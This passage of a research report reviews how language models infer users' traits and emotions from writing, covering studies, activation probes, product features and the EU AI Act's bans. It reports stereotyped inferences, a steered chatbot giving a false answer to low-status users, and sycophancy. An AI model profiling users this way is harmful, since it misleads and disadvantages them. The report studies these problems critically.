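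Ordinary writing gives much weaker results than the therapy conversations. Tieleman and colleagues list earlier studies that compared people's Facebook posts or text messages with their questionnaire scores and found correlations of 0.29 to 0.39. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that the estimate accounts for, here 8% to 15%, compared with 45% for the therapy conversations. In one Facebook study, the correlation was 0.39 for White participants but only 0.13 for Black participants. Most of these studies used older methods, and a current language model may do better. The review *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports that models trained on Reddit posts often do worse on Twitter or clinical text.

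Models can also score well by using something other than the person's words. Tieleman and colleagues cite work showing that many models tested on a widely used set of scripted interviews got their accuracy from the interviewer's prompts. In *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings* (2025), GPT-5.5 was the most accurate of the methods compared at sorting social media posts into depressive and non-depressive. But the label describes the post, and someone who is not ill can write a depressive post by quoting a song lyric or after a bad day.

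A 2026 review, *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, includes a study of private diaries in which a version of GPT-3.5 with extra training classified 90% of cases correctly. It correctly identified about 95% of the people without depression but, according to Tieleman and colleagues, only 62% of those with it. Missing more cases in exchange for fewer false positives can make sense when a condition is rare. At a base rate of 5%, about 42% of the model's positive results would be correct, compared with 17% for the balanced 80% classifier. These error rates are rough because the diary study had only 91 users.

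Research on suicide risk mostly tests whether a model recognises talk of suicide. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* compared GPT-4o mini's answers about text that teenagers had typed on their phones with those of trained human coders. Without examples in the prompt, the model did not distinguish suicidal language well from signs of depression or anxiety, so the researchers added eight examples. A chatbot's crisis detector needs to recognise suicidal language, but this means classifying what someone has written, not inferring a risk they keep hidden.

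*Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* reports that models including GPT-4o mini caught 94% of risky journal entries and cleared 91% of the others. The entries were synthetic, which raises the same doubt as SynthPAI's invented Reddit users. Even at those rates, if one writer in 100 were at risk, about nine in ten alarms would be false. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* uses real records of US veterans, and its models matched or beat word counting in several settings. But clinicians wrote those notes, so the experiment doesn't show what a veteran's own messages would reveal.

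There is much less evidence on other conditions. The review of chatbots in mental health includes a study of social anxiety in which a model's estimates correlated strongly (0.79) with a standard questionnaire, but the text came from clinical interviews. The 2018 review of digital footprints found nine articles on health of any kind, five of which used language. Du and colleagues' AutoProfiler extracted health details from Reddit histories, but there were no independent facts to check them against.

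### Expressed and felt emotion

A message can express an emotion its writer doesn't feel, and even more often writers feel emotions their messages don't express. Someone who writes "Fine, I'll redo the slides" may be furious, tired or content. Expressed emotion is what a competent reader would find in the text, while felt emotion is the writer's own state, which researchers usually measure by asking the writer. Most training and test data record only expressed emotion, because hiring readers to label texts is cheaper than finding the writers.

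Readers often disagree about which emotion a text expresses. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) analyses Reddit comments that three to five people each labelled with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". All of them chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the comments, and no two people shared a label for 6.3%. Many short comments may have no single correct label.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who marked every emotion they thought each of their own posts expressed, using the same 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post, three who matched the writer in age group, gender and race and three who differed on at least two of these. Five language models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

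The models agreed best with the authors' own labels, with an average F1 score of 0.40, compared with 0.32 for readers similar to the author and 0.28 for other readers. With 28 labels, most of them rare, random guessing would score far below the 0.5 expected in a balanced two-way test, so all three groups did better than chance. But on average across the emotions, only 38% of the models' labels matched the author's, and the models missed half of the labels the author had chosen. For grief, sadness and curiosity, readers similar to the author did as well as the models or better. More than half of the posts also contained images, so the scores do not reflect text alone. The authors labelled the emotions their posts expressed, which may differ from what they felt while writing.

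*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) comes closer to measuring what people felt. Customers had conversations with a customer service system that a person secretly operated. Afterwards, the customers reported their own emotions and outsiders labelled the same messages. The outsiders mostly missed fear, relief and admiration, which only the customer recorded in over 70% of the cases where anyone did. Customers, but never outsiders, sometimes reported that the list lacked the right word for the emotion.

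Readers' judgements are a poor check on whether a model has inferred a writer's emotion correctly. In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), three expert coders chose between the emotion a writer had disclosed and the one a model had proposed for the same passage. By majority vote, they preferred the model's answer in 97 cases (43.7%) and the writer's in 89 (40.0%). Two coders favoured the model and the third favoured the writers. A model's wrong answer can therefore seem more convincing than the true one, and a manager checking it against the text would have no way to notice the error.

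Two experiments from 2026 compared models' estimates with people's ratings of their own mood. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) used entries that US service workers wrote over several years in answer to the question "How are you feeling?" The workers also rated how pleasant their state was (valence) and how energised they felt (arousal). GPT-5's estimates correlated with these ratings at 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal. The estimates accounted for less than half of the variation in valence, even though the workers were describing their mood on request and nearly half of the entries in the training data were lists of feeling words. The arousal result also depended heavily on people whose earlier entries and ratings the model had seen.

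The same team tried to forecast how a person's mood would change by the next entry. Their best system used only the person's earlier ratings and none of the text. A model that reads a single message doesn't have those ratings.

In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a companion program estimated people's emotions from their accounts of daily life. Its estimates correlated with their own reports at 0.669 for valence (almost the same as in the other experiment), 0.538 for how much in control they felt, and only 0.236 for arousal. The program worked from transcripts, which do not record whether someone spoke slowly or shouted. Typed work messages don't convey voice either, and employees have more reason than diary writers to hide their feelings. In case C, a manager who asks a chatbot which employees are unhappy would therefore mostly learn which ones write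 unhappy messages.

### Disclosure, stereotype or signal

A model can correctly guess a writer's trait in several ways. The writer may have disclosed it, as when a man mentions his husband. The model may have used a real signal, a feature of the text that is more common among people with the trait. Or it may have applied a stereotype and happened to be right. A stereotype is an association that the model treats as stronger than it is among real people, or that doesn't exist among them.

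The clue alone does not show whether a guess is a stereotype or a sound inference. Liking "Wicked The Musical" was among the best predictors of male homosexuality in the Facebook data, although guessing that a man is gay because he likes musicals sounds like a stereotype. The formula combined that Like with many others, using a weight learned from thousands of users. A chatbot that sees one mention of a musical has to choose the weight itself, and there is reason to doubt that it would choose well.

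*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) tests which sexual orientation models give a person when they have to specify one. GPT-4o mini described 93% of 500 men as gay or bisexual, and 89% of 500 women as bisexual and none as lesbian. Three other models also named sexual minorities at rates far above their share of the population, and all four did so most often for Hispanic people. The models were generating descriptions, not reading anyone's writing, so the figures don't estimate their error in case A. They do suggest that a model may assume far too high a base rate of sexual minorities once a prompt raises sexual orientation. Ostrow and Lopez (2025) found in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* that models also write about these groups in stereotyped ways.

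To show that a model detects a real signal in someone's writing rather than applying a stereotype, researchers need labels from outside the text, such as private survey answers or clinical scales, and a score higher than the model would get by always giving the best single answer. Datasets with invented authors, such as SynthPAI, are unsuitable because a language model wrote the comments. Researchers also have to remove passages where people disclose the trait, so that the model has to infer it. The experiments differ considerably on both points.

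| Study | Source of the label | Could people have stated the trait outright? |
|---|---|---|
| Kosinski and colleagues, orientation | Profile field | Rarely: under 5% of gay users had liked an explicitly gay group |
| *Language Models Model Us*, orientation | Dating profile | Yes, with no filter |
| Lho and colleagues, depression | Questionnaire | Yes, the test invited it |
| Tieleman and colleagues, depression | Questionnaire | Yes, users discussed their mood and sleep |
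| Hryhoryeva and colleagues, mood | Writer's own rating | Yes, the question asked for it |

Every study in the table uses labels from outside the text, so a prediction is less likely to count as correct just because it fits a stereotype. Only the study that used Likes also comes close to separating a signal from open statements.

Deleting a list of words isn't enough to remove disclosures. *Unequal Voices* (2025) blacked out identity terms in model-written texts about queer and other people, but some of the texts still dealt with marriage, pregnancy or sexual health. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used a stricter design on complete ChatGPT histories donated by over 1,000 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They found personal information in 34.5% of the messages, then tested the inference of demographic traits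 only on people with no flagged messages in their conversations.

The same design would work for sexual orientation or depression. Researchers would need writing from people who had privately reported whether they have the trait, in roughly the proportions found in the population, and would have to drop everyone who had mentioned it in their writing. With a base rate of 5%, they would need thousands of volunteers to get a few hundred who have the trait. In Europe the collection would be special category data, so the researchers would first need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR.

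## Inferences nobody asked for: model internals, products and user surveys

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers asked a model for a guess and scored the answer. They can't rely on this method for unrequested inferences, because the model may never state them. Researchers have instead examined the internal state of open models and asked people how they feel about such inferences, while companies have published some facts about their own products.

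### Reading a user's traits from a model's activations

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as activations, for every word or part of a word, and the next layer uses these lists. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, each list has 5,120 numbers. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can save the lists and check whether they contain information about the user.

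The usual tool is a linear probe. This small classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here the *x*'s are the activations and the *θ*'s are the weights, which researchers set by training the probe on conversations where they already know the answer. Training the probe does not change the language model. Suppose there were only two activations, 1.5 and 1, and the weights for "this user is a child" were 2 and −1. The total would be 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the probe would give a probability of about 88% that the user is a child.

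Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used such probes to show people what a chatbot's activations revealed about them. They needed conversations with users of known age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. No suitable collection existed, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations, each with an imaginary user of a given kind. They dropped a non-binary gender category, partly because the generated conversations confused it with sexual orientation. After each conversation they added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and trained the probe on the activations at its last word. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations not used in training.

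The scores are less impressive than they look. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reports that a much simpler classifier, using only short sequences of words and letters and no language model, did about as well on the same conversations.

| Attribute | Chen and colleagues' probe | Wording alone | Always naming the most common group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (four groups) | 98% | 98% | 25% |
| Gender (two groups) | 94% | 92% | 50% |
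| Education (three groups) | 96% | 97% | 33% |
| Socioeconomic status (three groups) | 97% | 96% | 33% |

The models were instructed to make each imaginary user's trait show, so it was plain in the text. Part of the signal also came from the style of the model that wrote the conversation. When Garg trained the simple classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. The probe scores therefore neither establish nor rule out that Llama-2-Chat keeps a model of its user.

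Chen and colleagues also tried the probes on 19 real people, who asked the chatbot for help with a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the dashboard's guesses about age, gender and education matched what participants had reported 78% of the time on average. But all 19 had a university degree and were almost certainly in the "adult" age group, and 11 were women. A program that always answered "adult woman with a university education" would have been right about 86% of the time. Averaged over all the turns, the dashboard was right more often about men (70.4%) than about women (58.6%).

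### What happens when a user mentions miso soup

A better test separates what users state about themselves from what their interests suggest. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained their probes only on opening lines in which a user either named a trait ("I am a 16-year-old") or gave no personal information. They gave the probes a "no information" option and then ran them on 14,000 conversations built from templates, in which the user asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. Some conversations included only neutral items such as bread, while others included items stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian people or beer with men.

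The three models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, all small and open. None of the users had mentioned their ethnic origin, which is on the Article 9 list. After conversations with stereotypically Asian content, Gemma's probe labelled the user Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

When users asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Indirect requests sometimes revealed an assumption about the user. When asked for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. A model can therefore pass a test of direct questions and still tailor its writing to a stereotype of the user.

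Stating a trait did not always prevent a model from inferring a different one from stereotypes. In some conversations, users introduced themselves as members of one group and then mentioned things associated with another. Gemma's probe favoured the stereotyped group over the stated one for non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. Llama's probe misclassified the gender of some users up to 38.6% of the time.

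These conversations are artificial, with stereotypes in all six rounds of advice. In neutral conversations, the probes for Llama and Gemma also drifted towards classifying the user as a child. A probe trained on "I am Asian" may respond to miso soup because both relate to Asia. It would then be detecting the topic of the conversation, not a conclusion the model has drawn about the user.

### From an internal signal to a different answer

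Probes show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. One way to test for use is steering, which means changing the activations and seeing whether the answers change. Researchers add a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations (*x* + *Nv*, where *v* is the list of weights and *N* the strength) and let the model continue. In the example with two numbers, subtracting the weights once turns 1.5 and 1 into −0.5 and 2. The total drops to −3, and the probe's probability that the user is a child falls from 88% to about 5%.

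Chen and colleagues asked the chatbot 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, while steering it towards opposite kinds of user. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the intended users for 93% to 100% of the questions. Some of the changes in the answers were harmful. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it answered that there were no direct flights. A participant who had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day plan after changing the same setting. Three participants found that the answers became more detailed when they set their gender to male.

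Steering shows that these directions can affect the answers, but not how often they do so in an ordinary conversation. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) approached that question by comparing pairs of conversations on the same subjects, one of which contained hints about the user's race, gender or age, such as cultural references or slang. Both ended with a request for five films. In five open models, the hints changed the recommendations significantly in four to seven of nine conditions. Hints that the user was Black or a child had an effect in every model, while hints that the user was white had no effect in any.

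The researchers also measured how far the hints moved each model's activations. Where the films changed a lot, larger shifts in activations generally went with larger changes in the films' plots, with a correlation of 0.87 in the strongest case. They then suppressed the part of the activations associated with a hint in three of the models. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the share of films associated with the hinted race by 9 to 13 percentage points, but only at five times the strength needed to delete that part exactly. Telling the model to ignore demographics worked less well, and in Mistral-7B it sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped. Yan and colleagues don't claim that the models first infer who the user is. A person who mentions Kwanzaa may get films about Black families because of the subject alone.

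A model can also hold information about a user that does not affect its answers. *It's How You Ask* (2026) examined prompts that users had signed with a man's or a woman's name. A probe could identify the gender of the name up to 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The name did not change the model's answers, but styles of wording associated with gender did.

Models' assumptions about users' feelings have been studied less than their assumptions about demographic traits. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) asked models to score, from 0 to 1, how far a user was looking for things such as emotional support, validation or information. When one user wrote that a boyfriend had deleted all their photos, GPT-4o scored emotional support at 0.85, citing the user's distress. The researchers then trained probes to predict these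 scores from the models' activations, and steering with the probes changed how much the models flattered users. This suggests that something like the scored assumption also influences answers when nobody asks for a score. The assumption may often be wrong, because people in a separate study expected objective information more often from an AI than from a person asked the same question.

### Real conversations and the effect of topic

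The strongest evidence against a hidden profile comes from real conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) uses two collections of chats in which users reported their own traits. One holds 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries, and the other holds 26,521 conversations with people in India and the United States. The traits include ethnicity, religion and political stance, all listed in Article 9.

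Kimi K2.6, a strong open model, had to pick each user's traits based on a single conversation in the first collection. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Always naming the most common group | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 | 25.0 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 | 25.0 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 | 33.3 |
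| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |

Kimi beat the constant answer only for gender and English proficiency. Probes on two smaller models generally beat it in some layers, but their scores were low.

The researchers then added a question to the end of each conversation, such as what salary to ask for in a new job, and compared the advice from three models. Where groups differed significantly, recommendations for the two furthest apart differed by $360 on average and $571 at most. Recommendations in individual conversations differed by up to $20,000, mainly because of the topic. Earlier talk of luxury travel raised the recommended salary, while talk of a job search or a tight budget lowered it.

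Comparisons between pairs of users also show that discussing different topics widened the average gap between Gemma's salary recommendations by over $170, while belonging to different groups widened it by $14 or less. When two users had discussed the same topic, their recommendations differed by $1,494 on average if they belonged to the same group and by $1,508 if they did not. When they had discussed different topics, the figures were $1,678 and $1,681.

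Groups can still get different advice when a model infers nothing about their members. The models recommended slightly lower salaries to younger people, partly because younger people more often discuss looking for work. A rule against inferring age would not remove that difference.

This result is compatible with the earlier study by Neplenbroek and colleagues, because their templates filled each conversation with stereotypes, while real users mostly ask about other things. It suggests that one ordinary conversation reveals little to models of this size. But Neplenbroek and colleagues tested only one conversation at a time, and many chatbots can now also draw on a user's earlier conversations.

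### Memory, age prediction, crisis detection and advertising

Some products are designed to infer things about their users. In 2024 OpenAI added a memory feature to ChatGPT and said it was steering the chatbot away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked it to. In April 2025 OpenAI extended the feature so that ChatGPT could draw on all of a person's past conversations. It initially left out the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, saying that these regions required further outside reviews under local rules. When the extended memory became available there some weeks later, it was off by default.

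A stored memory need not be an inference. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish between facts that a system extracts from a user's messages and conclusions that go beyond those messages. If Alice asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, "Alice asked for sick leave" is a memory, while a conclusion about her health or her relationship with her manager is an inference. The note about depression in case D is also an inference, and whether an assistant may lawfully store it depends on Article 9 of the GDPR.

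Age prediction is a deliberate inference, so it isn't strictly incidental. In January 2026 OpenAI began using a model to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI says the model uses the account's age, the times of day the person is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. Adults it wrongly classifies as minors get a more restricted chatbot until they prove their age, for instance with a selfie. OpenAI planned to introduce the system in the European Union some weeks later than in other regions, to allow for local requirements.

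OpenAI also looks for signs of mental illness. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It reported about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares equal about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check these figures, since neither the conversations nor the detection system is public. The company warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably. If 0.15% of users were at risk, and a detector caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, only roughly 13% of the people it flagged would actually be at risk. The purpose of detection also matters, because showing a helpline number to someone who is not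 suicidal does less damage than recording a suicide risk in their file.

Advertising gives companies a reason to draw conclusions from chats. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its platforms, starting in December. It said it would not choose advertisements based on conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, which is close to the list in Article 9. Even so, the change did not apply at first in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, probably because of their data protection laws.

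In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, beginning with adults in the United States on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It promised not to show them to users it believed to be under 18, or next to sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics. To keep advertisements away from those topics, a company has to detect which conversations concern them, just as it would to target users based on the same data. It can discard the result immediately, whereas a company that targets users has reason to keep it.

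### Can people foresee what a model will infer?

People can avoid an unwanted inference only if they realise that a text allows it. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested this awareness in 240 adults in the United States, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. The researchers chose 32 short texts from SynthPAI, the dataset of invented Reddit users, so that a language model could infer one of eight traits from each. Every participant saw four texts and rated, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", whether a model could infer each trait.

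On average, participants recognised the right trait in 48% of cases. Random answers would have been right in 40%, because two of the five points on the scale counted as a yes. Location was the easiest trait to recognise, at 67%, and occupation the hardest, at 21%. 8% of participants recognised all four traits, and 14% recognised none. Age, gender, education and how often people used chatbots made no significant difference.

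Participants also expected inferences that the texts did not support. A second score, which gave equal weight to recognising the right trait and ruling out the other seven, averaged 0.58. The researchers compare this with 0.40 for random answers, but a participant who marked every trait "unlikely" without reading the text would have scored 0.50, so the result is weaker than that comparison suggests.

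After learning which trait the model could infer, participants rated how concerned they would be about including the text in a chat. Of the 240 participants, 28% were not at all concerned about any of their four texts, while 44% were at least slightly concerned about all of them. Concern hardly varied between traits, but the eight traits did not include health, politics, religion or sexual orientation. The texts were about invented people, so participants' own information was not at risk.

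Finally, participants tried to rewrite each text so that a model could no longer infer the trait, and succeeded 28% of the time. ChatGPT, with a simple prompt, succeeded 50% of the time. Rescriber, a tool that finds and replaces personal details, succeeded at most 24% of the time, counting only the texts where it found something to replace. In a comment about "travel snaps by my wife", for example, it changed "my wife" to "a family member", but the model still inferred that the writer was probably married.

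Most people paraphrased, which usually left the clue in place. Vaguer wording or deletion worked better. One text mentioned the ghost of an executed monarch in the Residenz, a palace in Munich. ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace", but the model still identified the city. A participant prevented the inference by writing about an executed man at a "local ghost story spot". Users can hardly do this for every message, and it removes detail that might have made the chatbot's answer useful.

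### When people accept inferences about themselves

Monteiro and colleagues had 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States upload their chat histories to a tool the researchers had built. The tool extracted facts from the messages, drew inferences from them and linked each inference to the messages behind it. Each participant rated about 12 inferences, for a total of 215. Participants chose half of these, and the tool added those it scored as most sensitive.

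Participants judged 77% of the inferences accurate and were mostly curious about them. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, which averaged 1.7. Intrusive but unsurprising inferences averaged 3.2, and those that were neither averaged 4.8. One participant was startled by the suggestion that she might be socially isolated. She didn't dispute it, but she hadn't expected the system to infer it from her earlier conversations.

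Participants agreed that 15 inferences were correct but were still uncomfortable with them. One of these concerned legal records and gender identity, which the participant considered sensitive in the current political climate. Another 22 were wrong and also made participants uncomfortable. Some of these errors arose because the tool treated pasted text as a description of the user, as when it took a detail from a job advertisement as a fact about the participant who had pasted it in. A model that stores conclusions about its user from everything in a chat will make the same mistake with a friend's messages or a character in a short story.

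Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. Participants' average comfort rating was 3.75 for the chatbot's provider using it to improve later conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. They were most reluctant to share inferences about their relationships and least reluctant to share those about their interests. Several objected to a conclusion drawn for one purpose being used for another. One had asked for ideas about acting for a university course and did not want the system to record acting as an interest.

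The participants were mostly young and familiar with AI, and all agreed to let a research tool analyse their chat histories, so people with stronger objections probably stayed away. They also reacted to what the researchers' tool could infer, which may differ from what ChatGPT infers or stores. Their ratings describe how they felt during a session of about 90 minutes in which they could see every inference and the messages behind it. An applicant whose posts a recruiter has pasted into a chatbot, as in case B, does not see the inferences or which posts they were based on.

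## What Article 5 of the AI Act bans, and how much inference from writing escapes it

An applicant who never learns of an inference cannot object to it, so it matters whether the law forbids the inference itself. Each ban in Article 5 of the AI Act has several conditions, and a practice must meet all of them to be prohibited. The two bans closest to incidental inference, point (f) on inferring emotions and point (g) on biometric categorisation, both cover faces, voices and typing rhythm. Point (g) does not cover the words a person writes, but lawyers can still argue about whether point (f) does.

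### Inferring emotions at work and in education

Point (f) bans "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person" at work and in education institutions, unless the system has a medical or safety purpose. It applies to providers who put such a system on the market and to deployers who use one.

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission reads most of these terms broadly. A workplace is any physical or virtual space where people do the tasks an organisation gives them, and the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. A school breaks the ban if it requires students to use a language-learning app that detects emotions, but people may use the same app on their own. An employer that infers anger still breaks the ban if it calls the anger an "attitude". The guidelines do not count pain, tiredness, illness or a smile as emotions. A broadcaster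 may count how often its newsreaders smile, but software that concludes from a smile that someone is happy infers an emotion.

The medical exception covers only certified medical devices, and the safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, not the prevention of theft. Neither exception covers general monitoring of stress or a system to detect burnout or depression among staff. Excluding the latter is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that identifying an illness is not emotion recognition. Presumably the Commission assumes that such a system would detect the illness through emotions.

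The guidelines also cover emotions that a system detects incidentally. Software that looks for aggressive visitors at a football stadium will also analyse the security staff. The Commission leaves it outside the ban because assessing employees is not the software's main objective, but the stadium must ensure that staff suffer no disadvantage. An office chatbot that adjusts its tone when an employee sounds irritated seems similar, although the Commission does not mention chatbots in this passage. If the comparison holds, most unrequested inferences at work fall outside point (f).

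### Whether the emotion ban covers writing

Whether the ban in point (f) covers inferences from text depends on the European Commission's added condition that the system use biometric data. The condition comes from Article 3(39) of the Act, which defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from such data. Point (f) does not use that term, but the Commission applies the definition so that the ban matches the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. Those rules are an entry in Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, and a duty in Article 50 to tell people when such a system is operating on them.

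In the guidelines' examples, the ban covers software that infers emotions from the way someone types, but not software that infers them from written text to define the tone of an article. The second example concerns an article's tone rather than an employee's mood, so on its own it would leave room for argument. But the Commission also excludes all emotion inference that doesn't use biometric data.

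Someone could try to get around this limit by arguing that wording is biometric data. The Act's definition includes data from technical processing of behavioural characteristics, and choosing words is a kind of behaviour. Desai and colleagues found that some models can name a prolific writer from a single text, so style can work a little like a fingerprint. The Commission, however, describes behavioural biometrics as movements and motor skills, such as gait, signatures, eye movements and the touch of fingers on a keyboard. A court would have to read that description very broadly to include vocabulary.

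A more promising argument is that point (f) should not be limited to biometric data. The legislators had a defined term for emotion recognition from biometric data and did not use it there. They mentioned biometric data expressly in point (g), so a court could take the difference as deliberate. Their reasons for the ban also apply to text. In recital 44, they cite the limited reliability of emotion inference, the way that expressions of emotion vary between cultures and situations, and the imbalance of power at work and in education. Inferring emotion from text is not obviously more reliable than inferring it from facial expressions, given how often the models' labels differed from the author's own in the experiment by Li and colleagues. An employee wrongly reported as resentful suffers the same harm whether the software measured typing speed or analysed sentences.

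Without the limit to biometric data, though, the Act would treat text oddly. Emotion recognition that escapes the ban normally counts as high-risk, which brings duties but no prohibition. Emotion inference from text is not on the high-risk list as such, so a shop could run a program on its customers' emails almost without restriction, but would break the law by running it on its employees' emails. An email program that warns an employee that a draft sounds angry might also be illegal. Recital 44 gives the Commission some support too, because it mentions biometric data when describing the intrusive effects of emotion inference, although not in the sentence that calls for the ban. The Commission adds that all the bans should be interpreted narrowly, because breaches of them interfere the most with other people's freedom and lead to the highest fines.

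The call for narrow interpretation is the weaker part of this case. It helps a court choose between possible meanings of a text, and "AI systems to infer emotions" does not naturally mean "from biometric data". The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what point (f) covers. The Court would probably keep some limit, because without one the ban might cover ordinary office software, with fines of up to €35 million. It could also ban text analysis that assesses identifiable employees but allow tools that help people with their own writing. An employer who analyses only words therefore has a good but uncertain defence for now.

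Point (f) faces little political pressure to change. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first annual review of the bans, most member states at the relevant meeting saw no need to amend Article 5. A public consultation drew 547 responses, and slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans. Many suggestions were to broaden point (f), but the Commission mentions migration as the setting, not text. It saw no immediate need for a change and marked the subject for further consideration.

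### Biometric categorisation

Point (g) bans systems that "categorise individually natural persons based on their biometric data" to infer their sexual orientation or sex life, race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. This list overlaps heavily with Article 9 of the GDPR, but the text of point (g) itself limits the ban to categorisation based on biometric data. The European Commission therefore has firm grounds for excluding categorisation by clothes, accessories such as crosses, and social media activity. The formula that Kosinski and colleagues built from Facebook Likes would fall outside the ban, even though it inferred sexual orientation.

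The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) repeat these exclusions and add an example about text. A content moderation tool that sorts posts in a way that reveals their authors' political opinions is not biometric categorisation, because it does not sort them from biometric data.

Unlike writing, photographs on a social media profile can fall under point (g), which bans using biometric data to sort people by assumed political or sexual orientation. The European Commission gives the example of a system that uses biometric data from uploaded photos to sort a platform's users by assumed political orientation, then sends them targeted political messages. A recruiter who gives a chatbot an applicant's whole profile can therefore come under the ban by moving from questions about the captions to questions about the applicant's face.

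The ban applies even if a system's guesses are inaccurate. The guidelines' examples include systems that merely claim to deduce race from a voice or religion from a face, so a company could not defend itself by showing that its guesses were poor.

Point (g) lists race but not ethnic origin or health, which are also sensitive traits. According to the European Commission, a system that infers a patient's state of health from their gait is high-risk rather than banned. A system that infers a customer's gender from keystrokes carries out biometric categorisation, but that does not make it banned or high-risk, because gender is not one of the GDPR's special categories.

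### Voice, typing rhythm and transcripts

Many chatbots now accept speech and images as well as text, so the same question about the same person can be legal or banned depending on what the user uploads. The table follows the Commission's reading, and its middle column assumes that no medical or safety exception applies.

| What the model analyses | An employee's emotions, point (f) | Politics, religion or sexual orientation, point (g) |
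|---|---|---|
| Words of a message | Outside the ban, though the wording leaves doubt | Outside the ban |
| Typing rhythm | Banned | Banned |
| Sound of a voice | Banned | Banned |
| Transcript of a recording | Outside, for the same reason as a message | Outside the ban |
| Face in a photograph | Banned | Banned |

The row on transcripts is an inference from the rule for text, since the guidelines do not discuss transcripts. A chatbot that analyses only the transcript of a recorded meeting does not receive the tone or speed of the voices. A manager who uploads the recording itself may give the model both, and so move from a practice that the Commission allows to one that it considers illegal.

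Even when speech is recorded, point (f) protects only some speakers. The European Commission considers it illegal for a call centre to track its employees' anger by voice recognition, but legal under this ban to track its customers' anger. Since both speak on the same call, the company has to keep its employees' speech out of the analysis. It may use emotion recognition for an employee's own training if the results don't reach the personnel department or affect the person's job. A tool that measures the emotional tone of a team's video calls is illegal even if the company only wants to prevent conflicts.

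Outside work and education, the AI Act treats inferring emotions from a voice as high-risk but does not ban it. This could affect AI companions, which are chatbots designed for friendship or emotional support. The European Commission does not treat language-based companions as high-risk in themselves, but it thinks some could be if they infer emotions from voice or video calls.

### Bans that do not require biometric data

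Four of the original bans can apply to an inference from writing, but each also requires a particular purpose or a harmful result.

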